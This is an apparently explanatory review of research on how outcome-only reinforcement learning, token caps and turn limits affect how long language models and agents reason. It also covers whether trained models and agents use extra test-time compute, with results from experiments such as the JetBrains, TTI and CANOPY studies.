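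Here the researchers used budget forcing during training, which made the model answer whenever a rollout hit the cap. The long method can then earn a reward without finishing. In the two-method example, its expected reward overtakes the short method's once about a quarter of its forced answers are correct (0.08 + 0.90 × 0.25 ≈ 0.30). The trained model kept almost all of its accuracy at 64k but did not improve at 8k.

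Forced-answer training may have shown no gain at 8k partly because of how the model was evaluated. The researchers forced answers during training but not during evaluation, where an unfinished response still scored zero. In their separate test of the starting model, forcing an answer at about 8k raised accuracy from 5.6% to 21.7%. Forced-answer training could therefore have improved the answers a model gives when interrupted without raising its score in this evaluation. This matters because some developers, including Khatri and colleagues, already interrupt long rollouts this way.

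Zavidnyi and colleagues suspected that GRPO's length normalisation, which averages over each rollout's tokens, might favour short reasoning. They divided by the fixed cap instead of the rollout's length, and the results barely changed, so this bias is not the main cause here.

The weak KL penalty made no clear difference. The strong one preserved much more accuracy at 64k but roughly halved the gain at 8k, which Zavidnyi and colleagues describe as a trade-off.

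The trade-off looks better at intermediate budgets. At 16k tokens, the model with the strong penalty scored 57.5%, about the same as standard GRPO and well above the starting model's 34.2%. At 32k, it scored 69.4%, compared with 56.5% for standard GRPO and 65.4% for the starting model. A developer who expects users to allow 16k to 32k tokens would lose no accuracy by using the strong penalty. The GSM8K-trained model also beat the starting model at 32k, with 70.6%.

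GRPO applies the KL penalty to the tokens in training rollouts, all of which stop by the cap, so the penalty never directly constrains what the model does past the cap. It still protects long reasoning, presumably because keeping the model close to its starting point on short text also limits changes to its behaviour on long text. However, He and colleagues dropped the penalty because it held back improvement in the later stages of their training.

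### Supervised training can cause the same loss

Zavidnyi and colleagues also tested whether the effect occurs without reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen to imitate its own correct responses in two separate runs, each using a different set of reasoning traces. In one set, the reasoning had ended naturally within 4k tokens. In the other, the reasoning would have run longer, but the researchers cut it at 4,096 tokens, made the model answer, and kept the traces with correct answers. Both runs used the same settings and number of updates.

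| Training traces | Accuracy at 8k | Accuracy at 64k | Difference from starting model at 8k | Difference at 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally short | 7.8% | 83.0% | −1.4 | +4.3 |
| Cut at 4,096 tokens | 18.5% | 40.4% | +9.3 | −38.4 |

Training on naturally short traces preserved scaling, while training on cut traces damaged it more than any of the reinforcement learning variants did. So the loss of scaling is not specific to reinforcement learning, and short training examples do not necessarily cause it.

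The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the cut. Traces that end naturally within 4k tokens probably come from easier problems than longer traces, so the two sets may also differ in difficulty. The cut traces are also all about the same length, while the natural ones can end anywhere below 4k. Still, the gap of more than 40 points at 64k is too large to dismiss.

Forcing answers during reinforcement learning preserved long reasoning, but training the model to imitate cut traces with forced answers destroyed it. A likely reason is that the supervised traces taught the model to end its reasoning at about 4k tokens, even in the middle of an argument. In the reinforcement learning run, the researchers' program, rather than the model, supplied the ending when a rollout hit the cap.

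An experiment in *s1* (2025), the paper that introduced budget forcing, fits this explanation. It compared supervised training on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens with training on sequences of up to 32,768. The shorter limit cut off 74% of the examples, often before the answer, and left them without an ending. The resulting model had seen fewer examples of how to finish, and it reasoned for longer, averaging 20,721 tokens on AIME 2024 compared with 6,984 for the other model. It was also less accurate, scoring 30% compared with 50%.

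### Repeated guessing and the probability of stopping

The JetBrains experiments explain how training can shorten reasoning. Setlur and colleagues study how outcome-only training can instead teach a model to reason for longer, even past the training cap.

They start from a simplified model of reasoning as repeated guessing. Suppose each guess fails with probability *p*, the guesses are independent, and the model can tell perfectly whether a guess is right. If it makes up to *k* guesses, its chance of failing is

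$$P(\text{failure}) = p^k$$

If each guess fails with probability *p* = 0.9, one guess succeeds 10% of the time, 10 guesses succeed 65% of the time, and 20 succeed 88% of the time. Training can improve the model by lowering *p*, which makes each guess better, or by raising the number of guesses *k*, which makes the model keep trying, but only raising *k* creates a use for extra test-time compute.

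Raising *k* helps only if the model is better at checking answers than at producing them, because a model that cannot recognise a correct answer has no way to choose among its guesses. To test this, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on two tasks. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and checking an equation is much easier than finding one. In multiplication of large numbers, checking an answer can take as much work as computing it.

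On Countdown, models trained with caps of about 500 to 1,000 tokens kept improving at test budgets 8 to 16 times as large, but on multiplication, a 16-fold increase raised accuracy by 2% at most. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on multiplication traces that included checks of intermediate steps, the trained model did extrapolate. Those traces came from stronger models and may have taught it more than checking, but the result supports the idea that checking ability matters. The Countdown result also shows that a short cap does not always prevent extrapolation. Several guesses can fit within a few hundred tokens, so training can reward the model for trying again.

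Penalties on wrong answers can then increase *k*. When GRPO penalises a finished wrong answer, the tokens it makes less likely include the marker that ends the response, so other tokens become more likely. In a model that already tends to check its work, these include words such as "Wait" that begin another check.

Setlur and colleagues illustrated this with a tiny policy that chooses among 100 guesses and a stop action. Initially, it was very likely to stop and very unlikely to make the right guess. GRPO lengthened the average attempt from 15 guesses to 45, then shortened it once the policy had learned the right guess. When the researchers removed the penalties and kept only the rewards for success, attempts did not get longer or succeed more often.

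In the same comparison on language models, removing the penalties stopped response length and the number of checks from growing on Countdown, and accuracy fell. On maths problems, removing them led to more responses that ended in repeated text. On hard maths problems, doubling the test budget widened the lead of the model trained with penalties.

### Why penalties can either lengthen or shorten reasoning

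Setlur and colleagues found that penalties lengthen reasoning, while Zavidnyi and colleagues attribute shorter reasoning to them. These findings are compatible if the penalties fall on different kinds of failure, an inference that neither paper tested directly.

A finished wrong answer includes the marker that ends the response, so penalising the answer makes the model less likely to produce that marker. A rollout cut off by the training cap contains only tokens that continue the response, so penalising it makes the model more likely to stop.

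A simple calculation makes the difference more precise. Suppose the model stops with the same probability *s* after every token, so its average natural length is 1/*s*. Let θ be the model's internal score for stopping, with *s* = 1/(1 + *e*^−θ). The log-probability of a rollout then changes with θ as follows:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\log P(\text{finish after } L \text{ tokens}) = 1 - Ls$$

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\log P(\text{still unfinished after } B \text{ tokens}) = -Bs$$

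A penalty moves θ in the direction that makes the rollout less likely. Penalising a finished answer that is shorter than average therefore lowers the chance of stopping, while penalising a truncated rollout always raises it. If the average natural length is 10,000 tokens and the cap is 8,000, a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gives a value of 0.8 and a truncated rollout gives −0.8. Equal penalties on the two would then cancel out if GRPO did not average over length. Whether the model becomes more or less likely to stop depends on which failure is more common and on the lengths of its correct answers.

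The formula also qualifies the account in Setlur and colleagues' paper, because penalising a finished wrong answer that is longer than average makes stopping more likely, too. In a real model, the stopping probability varies with the text, staying near zero in mid-sentence and rising after a stated answer, so the calculation is only a guide to whether training makes stopping more or less likely.

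Most of the guessing policy's early failures were attempts that stopped too soon. In the JetBrains runs on DeepScaleR, by contrast, about 79% of the starting model's responses exceeded 8k tokens, so most penalties fell on truncated responses.

If this explanation is right, the same model should behave differently when trained with different caps. Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy maths problems with caps of 4k, 8k and 16k tokens. The 4k-trained model did best at a test budget of 4k but gained nothing between 8k and 32k, and it often stopped early with a wrong answer. Like the JetBrains researchers, they attribute this to training that penalised attempts that might have succeeded after more than 4k tokens. The 8k-trained model made the best use of larger test budgets.

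Raising the cap further, to 16k, produced a model that did worse with a 16k budget than the model trained at 8k. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to noisier updates, since a single score covers a much longer rollout. They therefore recommend the smallest cap that lets most responses finish and still leaves room for useful checking, and they use this rule to raise the cap in stages as problems get harder.

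### When the model continues past the cap

A model that learns not to stop early can still fail because of a second problem, which Wu and colleagues call distribution shift. A model trained under a 16k-token cap never has to continue from 50,000 tokens of its own reasoning during training. If it reaches that length at test time, its text often becomes repetitive and verbose.

Their argument is consistent with a model succeeding in some unfamiliar contexts. If training has taught the model a general procedure, such as proposing an answer, checking it and revising it, the model may be able to repeat that procedure for much longer than it did in training. The Countdown results suggest that this sometimes happens, but Wu and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems reliably teaches such a procedure.

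Setlur and colleagues encountered this limit in their own models, which tended to repeat earlier parts of their reasoning beyond a certain length. This repetition prevented further gains from longer responses. They attribute it to the starting model, so outcome-only training may have failed to remove the repetition rather than caused it.

Preventing a model from stopping may help if its only fault is stopping too early, but if it cannot reason well in long contexts, the extra thousands of tokens could be useless. The JetBrains test with "Wait" added too few tokens to give much evidence about reasoning in long contexts.

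A short cap may also limit which methods a model can learn. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* proposes that longer reasoning during training can lead a model to solve the same task in a different way that works better on unfamiliar problems. It reports the same benefit in looped transformers, which reason by passing data through the same layers repeatedly instead of writing text. Those models receive no penalty for an unfinished written answer, so the scoring of truncated rollouts cannot explain their improvement. In an ordinary language model, both the scoring and the limit on learnable methods could play a role.

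### Does the model represent the cap?

Zavidnyi and colleagues say their measurements cannot settle whether the model contains some representation of the 8,000 cap or training simply made its usual reasoning shorter. The name "budget internalization" might suggest that the model learns this number and counts towards it, but the measurements don't establish that.

With a 64k test budget, the Qwen model trained with an 8k cap wrote almost twice as many tokens on programming problems as on science questions, which suggests that it does not stop at a fixed count. A general habit of concise reasoning could explain this difference, but the model could also combine an estimate of its remaining budget with the demands of the task. Researchers could test this more directly by looking for a signal inside the model that tracks distance from the cap, then altering that signal to see whether the model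 stops at a different point.

Yang and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a model simply learns the cap as a number. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on prompts that each contained three problems, with 8,000 tokens to share among them, and rewarded each correct answer it completed before the cutoff. They then tested it on single problems. On AIME 2024, its average response fell only from 18,082 to 14,539 tokens, still well above the 8,000-token cap, and its accuracy stayed at 83.3%. Across nine maths benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.7%.

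The partial credit may explain why this model kept most of its long reasoning, because it still got credit for answers it finished before hitting the cap. Alternatively, the model may have learned to be brief mainly when a prompt contains three problems. Yang and colleagues compared their training costs with a standard GRPO run at 32k, but measuring how much the partial credit helped would require a standard run with one problem per prompt and the same 8,000-token cap.

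## What do trained agents do when given more turns?

Developers usually limit agents by turns as well as tokens. An extra turn can help an agent recover from a mistake by bringing in new information, such as an error message or a failed test. It also gives the agent more chances to get off task.

The two most detailed experiments appear to conflict on how trained agents use extra turns. Web agents trained with a short turn limit stopped early, and those trained with a long fixed limit explored aimlessly. But a coding agent trained with a 50-turn limit improved when researchers doubled the limit. The experiments used open models with 12 and 14 billion parameters.

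### Asking an agent to check again

In their prompting test, Shen and colleagues found that extra turns helped more than extra thinking, and they also recorded what the agent did with those turns. The agent had no further training and could take up to 30 steps on WebArena tasks that typically need about 6.

A single prompt to check again raised the agent's average success rate from 23.8% to 26.1% and changed its action about a quarter of the time. In one case, the agent had stopped after finding an address, then identified the task as changing that address. Longer reasoning before each action changed the action only 15% of the time, mostly by reordering subtasks.

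Combining the methods added little. One check plus longer thinking gave 26.3%, and one check plus a vote among sampled actions gave 27.4%. Repeated checks led the agent to replace some correct answers with wrong ones, and success fell on map tasks. The prompt also appears only when the agent tries to finish, so it cannot help an agent stuck halfway through. This led Shen and colleagues to train agents to use more steps.

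### Training web agents under different step limits

Their training method was simpler than GRPO. In each round, the agent attempted a batch of tasks, and they trained it to imitate the successful rollouts. They discarded the failures, including rollouts that ran out of steps.

The researchers first trained three agents on about 750 WebArena tasks, with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps, and tested them all with a limit of 30. The 5-step agent learned quickly, then got worse with more training. In the test, it often stopped too soon, although it was allowed six times as many steps as in training. The researchers point out that a short limit also produces fewer and shorter successes, so this agent had less to learn from.

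Ignoring unfinished rollouts did not prevent early stopping, just as masking them did not preserve long reasoning in the JetBrains maths experiment. The 5-step agent imitated only successes that took 5 steps or fewer.

The 20-step agent took more steps but learned slowly. The researchers read its rollouts and found that, early in training, it had come to favour actions such as going back or trying random links. As in the earlier example of an agent re-reading a file, some useless actions will be unusually common among the successes in any one batch, and the agent learns to repeat them. Long rollouts contain more such actions.

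The longer limit still helped on some sites, such as a shop-administration site where tasks require exploration, but it made little difference on a simpler copy of Reddit.

A game-playing experiment in *From Player to Master* (2026) also found that training with a very short turn limit hurt performance. It used GRPO to train a model that keeps notes between games, with rollouts of either 2 or 5 turns, then tested it over 10 consecutive games. The model trained on 5-turn rollouts performed better, and its lead widened as the games went on. But the lead was in cumulative performance, so a constant advantage in each game could also have widened it.

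### Raising the limit during training

Shen and colleagues' solution was a curriculum, which they call TTI (for test-time interaction), that starts with a short limit and raises it. The idea is that the agent first learns to complete simple tasks, then gets enough steps to explore and backtrack. They tried two schedules, where *h* is the limit in training round *i*:

$$h_i = \min(10 + i,\; 30) \qquad\text{or}\qquad h_i = \min(10 \times i,\; 30)$$

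The slower schedule adds one step per round. The faster one goes from 10 to 20 to 30 steps and stays there. After 10 rounds, the faster schedule reached 32.3% on the 62 WebArena test tasks and the slower one 29.5%, a difference of about two tasks. The slower schedule had only reached about 20 steps by then, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the speed of the increase from that of the final limit.

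The larger experiment provides better evidence. For WebVoyager, a benchmark of 427 tasks on 13 real websites, the researchers generated 128,000 practice tasks and trained for 12 rounds. They trained other agents for the full WebArena benchmark of 812 tasks. The table gives success rates when every agent was limited to 30 steps in the test.

| Step limit in training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
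| No further training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed at 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed at 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

Training with a fixed 30-step limit made the WebVoyager agent score more than 10 points lower than the untrained agent, even though the training limit matched the test limit. The curriculum agent's lead over the 10-step agent is much smaller, at about 24 tasks on WebVoyager and 19 on WebArena, and the WebArena difference could easily be due to chance.

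Rollout lengths on a separate set of tasks help explain the scores. The agent trained with a 10-step limit used fewer steps as training went on. With a 30-step limit, the agent's rollouts soon became much longer while its success fell. With the curriculum, rollouts first became shorter, then lengthened once the limit reached 30, and the agent went back to earlier pages and started new searches more often. Its reasoning before each action became shorter, so it spent more of its compute on acting.

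A recipe task shows the intended behaviour. The agent had to find an apple pie recipe with at least 4 stars and more than 50 reviews, and report the baking temperature. Early in training, it kept returning to the first recipe it found. The fully trained agent abandoned one recipe because of a pop-up it could not close, rejected another that gave no temperature, and returned to the listing to find a third.

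More exploration was not always better. The curriculum agent solved 45.2% of tasks on GitHub and 48.3% on Amazon, while the 10-step agent solved 70.9% and 74.1%. These figures are rough because each site had only about 33 tasks, but the researchers also saw the agent leave a site to search Bing when the site's own filters would have worked. In another task, it needed a GitHub project from 2022, noted that the one it had found was from 2021, and submitted it anyway. An agent like this needs better judgement about the evidence it has already gathered, which more steps alone will not provide.

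A long fixed turn limit can also cause problems in training without an outcome reward. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a research agent trained by distillation, meaning that it learned to match another model's predictions. With a fixed limit of 75 tool turns, its validation score was at first close to that of a 25-turn run, then declined with further training. Its developers attribute the decline to long sequences of poor actions after the agent has lost the right line of research, and they raise the limit gradually instead. Early training may be a bad time to collect long rollouts, whatever the training signal.

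### Training at 50 turns and testing at 100

The main contrary evidence comes from *Explore More, Drift Less*, in which Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that outcome-only training can work well for long agent tasks if developers sample enough attempts at each task and keep the model from drifting. Their method, CANOPY, is a version of GRPO with a KL penalty.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes and runs Python code to do everyday tasks in simulated apps. The reward was 1 if the final state passed every test and 0 otherwise. Training used only 90 tasks, with 32 rollouts of each task per update and a limit of 50 turns and about 32,000 tokens. At test time, they raised the limit to 100 turns and 61,000 tokens. The table shows average success over four runs on the 168 normal test tasks and 417 harder ones, some of which use apps absent from training.

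| Model | Test limit | Normal tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 turns, 32k tokens | 22.8% | Not reported |
| Starting model | 100 turns, 61k tokens | 32.4% | 19.7% |
| Trained model | 50 turns, 32k tokens | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| Trained model | 100 turns, 61k tokens | 83.2% | 66.1% |

The trained model did extrapolate. It gained 3.7 points on the normal tasks and 11.5 on the harder ones, where the gain is equivalent to solving about 48 more tasks.

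On the normal tasks, however, the starting model gained 9.6 points from the same increase, more than twice the trained model's gain. But the trained model had far fewer failures left to fix, and the larger limit removed about 18% of them, compared with about 12% of the starting model's. Its smaller gain therefore does not necessarily mean that training made extra turns less useful. On the harder tasks, where the trained model gained most, there is no figure for the starting model at 50 turns, so the experiment cannot show whether training increased or reduced the benefit of extra turns there.

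When the researchers raised the limit, they also lowered the sampling temperature from 0.9 to 0.6, which makes the model's choices less random, and applied a method for extending its context window. Some of the gain may come from the lower temperature. Pu and colleagues found the largest improvements on the hardest tasks and on unfamiliar apps, where extra turns should matter most, but those tasks also had the most room for any kind of improvement.

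They then applied the same principles to software repair, training Qwen3.5-9B on 5,639 tasks with a limit of 80 turns and about 36,000 tokens. None of the tasks came from a codebase that appears in the test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the model's success rate rose from 31.3% to 47.9% at the training limit, and to 50.2% with a larger limit. The larger limit added only 2.3 points, and there is no figure for the starting model at that limit.

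The software reward also included a penalty of 0.2 for crashing, timing out or failing to produce a usable patch. An agent that ran out of time with nothing to submit therefore scored worse than one that submitted a wrong patch. The small gain above the training limit came despite this added incentive to submit a patch in time.

### How often a group of rollouts provides a signal

CANOPY's large groups address a weakness of GRPO: a task teaches the model nothing if all its rollouts succeed or all fail. Suppose each rollout succeeds independently with probability *p*, and there are *n* rollouts in the group. All of them succeed with probability *p*^*n*, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of getting a mixture is what remains:

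$$P_{\text{signal}} = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For a hard task with *p* = 0.05, the rollouts almost never all succeed, so the group provides a signal unless they all fail. With 8 rollouts, all fail 66% of the time and the group provides a signal 34% of the time. With 32 rollouts, those figures are 19% and 81%.

A tight turn limit makes the problem worse by lowering *p*. If the limit cuts off half of the rollouts that would have succeeded, *p* drops to 0.025, and even a group of 32 provides a signal only 56% of the time. Pu and colleagues first ran the starting model on the hard tasks, then set a limit high enough to cover the successes they saw.

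They use the formula to explain why other developers found the hardest tasks harmful and removed them. With small groups, most hard tasks provide no signal, and most groups that do provide one contain a single success. That success gets an advantage of √(*n* − 1), so one lucky rollout dominates the update. At a success rate of *p* = 0.05, 83% of groups of 8 that provide a signal have only one success, compared with 40% of groups of 32 that provide one.

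The formula alone does not show that large groups are a better use of compute. With 32 rollouts, a developer could run four groups of 8 instead of one group of 32, which would raise the average number of informative groups from 0.81 to 1.35. Large groups might still be better because they compare each success with more failures, or because there are only 90 tasks to train on. Testing this would require an experiment that holds the total number of rollouts constant, which Pu and colleagues acknowledge they did not run.

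### Which parts of CANOPY matter

To test each part of the method, Pu and colleagues retrained the AppWorld agent six times, with one change each time. They ran each variant once and tested it at the training limit.

| Change to the full method | Success on normal tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | – |
| Partial credit for passing some tests | 77.7% | −1.8 |
| Average over each rollout's tokens first | 74.1% | −5.4 |
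| Remove the hardest tasks | 73.5% | −6.0 |
| Remove the KL penalty | 72.5% | −7.0 |
| Use 8 rollouts per group | 63.1% | −16.4 |
| Split each batch into two updates | 62.1% | −17.4 |

The KL penalty keeps the agent close to its starting model while it practises the same 90 tasks repeatedly. Runs with and without the penalty improved at nearly the same rate at first. After about 70 of the 90 updates, the actions of the agent without the penalty became much less varied and its improvement stalled. The penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.0001. In the JetBrains maths experiment, a coefficient ten times as large made no clear difference, possibly because that experiment used far more training problems.

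CANOPY's token-level loss averages over all the agent's tokens in the batch, so tokens in long rollouts count as much as those in short ones. In the original GRPO, tokens in long rollouts count less. Pu and colleagues argue that this gives too little weight to the long rollouts in which an agent recovers from errors. Both losses exclude the text that the environment returns, since the agent did not write it.

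The two largest differences are hard to interpret because each change altered more than one thing. Using groups of 8 also cut the total number of rollouts to a quarter. Splitting each batch in two was meant to test learning from slightly outdated rollouts, but it also doubled the number of updates and halved the data used for each. The smallest difference, for partial credit, is only suggestive because chance in the test runs alone gives each score an error of about half a point, and there is no estimate of how much scores vary between training runs.

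Much of CANOPY's success may also depend on reliable software. Agents in AppWorld run their own code, so one agent can crash a server that others are using and make their rollouts fail. Similar runs levelled off at around 47% before the researchers fixed this, and comparable methods reached 73% to 74% afterwards, a bigger change than any in the table.

None of the six variants was tested at 100 turns, so the table shows what helps an agent at its training limit but not which parts, if any, help it use extra turns.

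### Can both results be right?

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to because they varied different limits. Shen and colleagues varied the training limit and tested every agent at 30 steps, while Pu and colleagues kept the training limit fixed and varied the test limit. CANOPY therefore shows that an agent can improve when the test limit exceeds its training limit, but not whether a different training limit would have been better.

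CANOPY also stopped at twice its training limit. The JetBrains models were still ahead of their starting models at twice the limit but fell behind at eight times. A similar reversal seems unlikely on AppWorld, where the trained model leads by about 50 points, but no one has tested it at 400 turns.

The outcomes most plausibly differed because some limits fitted the tasks better than others. On WebArena, the 5-step limit was shorter than the typical task, and the 30-step limit was about five times as long as the typical task. AppWorld rollouts used an average of 42.5 of the 50 turns allowed, and the token limit stopped only 0.18% of them.

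The training methods may also matter. CANOPY compared successes with failures on the same task, which helps separate useful actions from ones that happen to appear in a success. Shen and colleagues trained their agents on successes alone. They also used a language model to judge practice rollouts, and its verdicts matched those of WebArena's checker 88.9% of the time. When the model wrongly accepted a long rollout, the agent learned to imitate every action in it. By contrast, AppWorld's tests check the final state directly.

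Memory is another untested difference. The web agents kept a list of all their past actions but, to save space, could see only the last three pages. An agent that cannot see what it found ten steps ago may well go back and look again. Running GRPO on the web tasks with a fixed limit of 30 steps would show whether the algorithm or the environment was responsible.

*Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to connecting the two. They trained agents of 7 and 14 billion parameters on AppWorld and on BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, with a range of fixed turn limits. Success rose with the limit at first, then levelled off, and longer limits used more compute with no systematic gain. On AppWorld, then, an overly generous limit did not cause the collapse that Shen and colleagues saw on WebVoyager.

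Zhang and colleagues also built a controller that can lower the limit as well as raise it. It finds the number of turns within which 90% of recent successes finished, adds a few more, and gradually moves the limit towards that total. They report that their controller led to better success than a curriculum that only raises the limit, and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step on AppWorld. Setting the limit by the length of successful rollouts is close to what Pu and colleagues did by hand.

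### Better recovery, not better individual steps

An agent might benefit from extra turns because training has made it better at fixing its mistakes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They compared GRPO-trained agents with their starting models on four benchmarks, giving each agent eight attempts at a task and varying the number of turns per attempt. The trained agents' lead grew as the turn limit rose, but under tight limits the starting model did better on some tasks.

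This is the opposite of the JetBrains result. The two results are compatible if tight caps taught the JetBrains models to be brief, while these agents learned to try something, read the error and try again, which requires several turns.

To compare individual decisions, Zhu and colleagues sampled 16 actions each from Qwen3-4B and its trained version in identical situations. They used two tasks in which they could score a single action. In FrozenLake, a grid puzzle, they could calculate the value of every move. In multi-turn programming, they ran the code from each turn against tests. The trained agent's actions were better in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of the programming ones.

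The result changed when the researchers inserted a mistake first. The trained agent then chose the better action in 65.7% of FrozenLake cases and 67.3% of programming cases. It also solved more of the tasks, 51.3% against 38.6% on FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% in programming.

During training on the programming task, the average reward for whole rollouts rose by 0.33 while the average score of individual steps fell by 0.10. An outcome-only reward allows this because a rollout in which the agent makes an error and fixes it scores the same as one without errors. That may be acceptable for an agent debugging code in an isolated container, but it is much less so for one that makes payments or deletes records, because the agent cannot fix some of those mistakes with another turn.

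### Long runs in larger models

Larger models do not always benefit from more turns either. Li and colleagues tested five models from 2025, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. When an agent tried to finish, the researchers' program prompted it to keep working until its context reached a set size. Most agents improved at first, then levelled off or got worse. Some fluctuated or declined from the start.

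Li and colleagues define the plateau as the point after which a larger context brings no statistically significant gain. For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, this was 112,000 tokens. The test compared this only with 128,000 tokens, using one run per budget on each of 189 tasks, so it could easily have missed a small improvement. Answers to individual tasks also switched between right and wrong as the budget grew. The researchers attribute this partly to agents losing track of earlier correct answers, and partly to randomness, since each budget used a fresh run.

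The researchers had two of the models summarise their progress before each turn or, in a separate test, revise their work using feedback from GPT-5. Handling the context better in these ways raised scores, but they still levelled off or declined with both methods. Because the experiment forced agents to continue, it does not show what they would do if they could choose when to stop.

Agents that can choose when to stop often leave extra turns unused. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches with a limit of 30 tool calls and 14.2 with a limit of 100, and its accuracy barely changed. This looks like the fixed habit that the JetBrains models learned, but Google has not published the training details that would show whether a turn limit during training caused it.

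Reinforcement learning can also produce agents that use many more turns. *MiroThinker* (2025) describes research agents trained first on example rollouts, then on pairs of better and worse rollouts, and finally with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers and a penalty for bad formatting. In the 30-billion-parameter version, the GRPO stage led to much longer sequences of tool calls and raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on average across four benchmarks.

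Calls and accuracy rose together during training, and the developers conclude that deeper interaction improves research ability. But accuracy could also have risen because GRPO taught the agent to search better, and they did not test the trained agent with its calls limited to the earlier number. They acknowledge that some of the extra calls were redundant. They also removed from the training data successes with repeated identical actions and failures in which the agent looped or gave up early. This may have prevented some of the wandering that Shen and colleagues saw.

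MiroThinker could make up to 600 tool calls in a context of 256,000 tokens, an average of about 430 tokens per call. To fit them in, it kept all its own reasoning and actions but only the five most recent tool results. The developers found that dropping the older results did not reduce performance, so a limited memory does not by itself make long runs useless. The best version scored 47.1% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, and its successor has since scored 88.2% (*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, 2026).

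The strongest evidence that agents can use very large token budgets comes from commercial models. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran leading models with far more tokens than evaluations usually allow. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones.

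These results show that not all trained agents stop benefiting from extra compute at the levels where small open models do. They are weaker evidence about outcome-only rewards, because the models' developers do not publish their full training methods. AISI also counts a task as solved once an agent first succeeds, so its curves, unlike Li and colleagues', cannot fall as the budget grows.

AISI found the largest gains where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark that gives agents little feedback of this kind, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

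## Does outcome-only training reduce the gain from repeated sampling?

Outcome-only training usually makes extra attempts less valuable, partly for the benign reason that the first attempt succeeds more often. But with dozens or hundreds of attempts per problem, some small maths models solve fewer problems after training than before. Small tests on agents have not shown this decline.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. Its chance of solving a given problem at least once is 51% with two attempts and 99.7% with 16 (1 − 0.7^16). If, after training, it always solves the first problem and never solves the second, it averages 50% however many attempts it gets. Training has then raised single-attempt accuracy by 20 points but removed the gain from repeated sampling.

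Real training rarely goes that far. OpenAI's o1, for example, still did better on AIME with a majority vote than with a single attempt.

### How one correct method crowds out another

An outcome-only reward gives no credit for knowing several ways to solve a problem. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 20% of the time and by method B 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. If it picks each option *i* with a probability *p* proportional to *e*^*z*, where *z* is its internal score for that option, the expected reward *J* changes with the scores as follows:

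$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

Here *J* is 0.25 and both methods earn a reward *r* of 1. One training step of size 1 raises A's score by 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 and B's by only 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375, because A appears in more rollouts. A's lead grows from 4 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1, although B is just as correct. In a 2025 blog post, Setlur and Kumar call this a "rich-gets-richer" effect. It is harmless on this problem, but if the model has learned a general preference for A, it does harm on problems where only B works.

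Two parts of GRPO counteract this effect. With a KL penalty, the ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of every correct response by the same factor, so A and B would stay at 4 to 1. Penalties on wrong answers also help, because they move probability from common wrong answers to less common answers. When Setlur and colleagues removed those penalties, their model's choice of next token became much less varied, and on Countdown it tried fewer distinct equations over the course of training.

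### Variety falls even on unsolved problems

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on maths problems with standard GRPO. They kept a running count of the training problems that each run had solved at least once, and compared it with the count from the same number of attempts by the starting model, before GRPO training. The training runs solved problems faster at first, but the starting models eventually solved more.

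During training, the models gave fewer distinct final answers than the starting models, even on problems they had never solved. This should not happen if training on one problem had no effect on the others. When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, the problem gives GRPO no signal, so the model should keep answering it exactly as the starting model does. The researchers conclude that a loss of variety on solved problems spreads to unsolved ones.

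They then tried rewarding unusual answers. One method counts how many times, *N*, the model has already given answer *a* to problem *x*, and adds a multiple of this bonus to the advantage:

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\} - b_0$$

With *b*₀ = 0.5, an answer seen fewer than four times gets a bonus and one seen more than four times gets a penalty. Without *b*₀, the bonus helped on training problems but not reliably on test problems, perhaps because it kept drawing the model back to answers already known to be wrong. A second method uses only the current group of rollouts and penalises an answer for each other rollout that gives it.

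The table shows pass@32 on maths tests, averaged over three runs. MATH is the easier set of training problems and DAPO the harder one.

| Model and training problems | GRPO, best checkpoint | GRPO, end of training | History bonus, end of training | Repetition penalty, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 46.5% | 39.5% | 41.7% | 42.6% |
| Llama, DAPO | 47.4% | 36.2% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
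| Qwen, MATH | 63.4% | 59.3% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen, DAPO | 62.7% | 58.0% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

With ordinary GRPO, pass@32 fell 4 to 11 points between the best checkpoint and the end of training, while pass@1 fell only about 0.4 to 2 points. A developer who tracked only single-attempt accuracy would have missed most of the decline.

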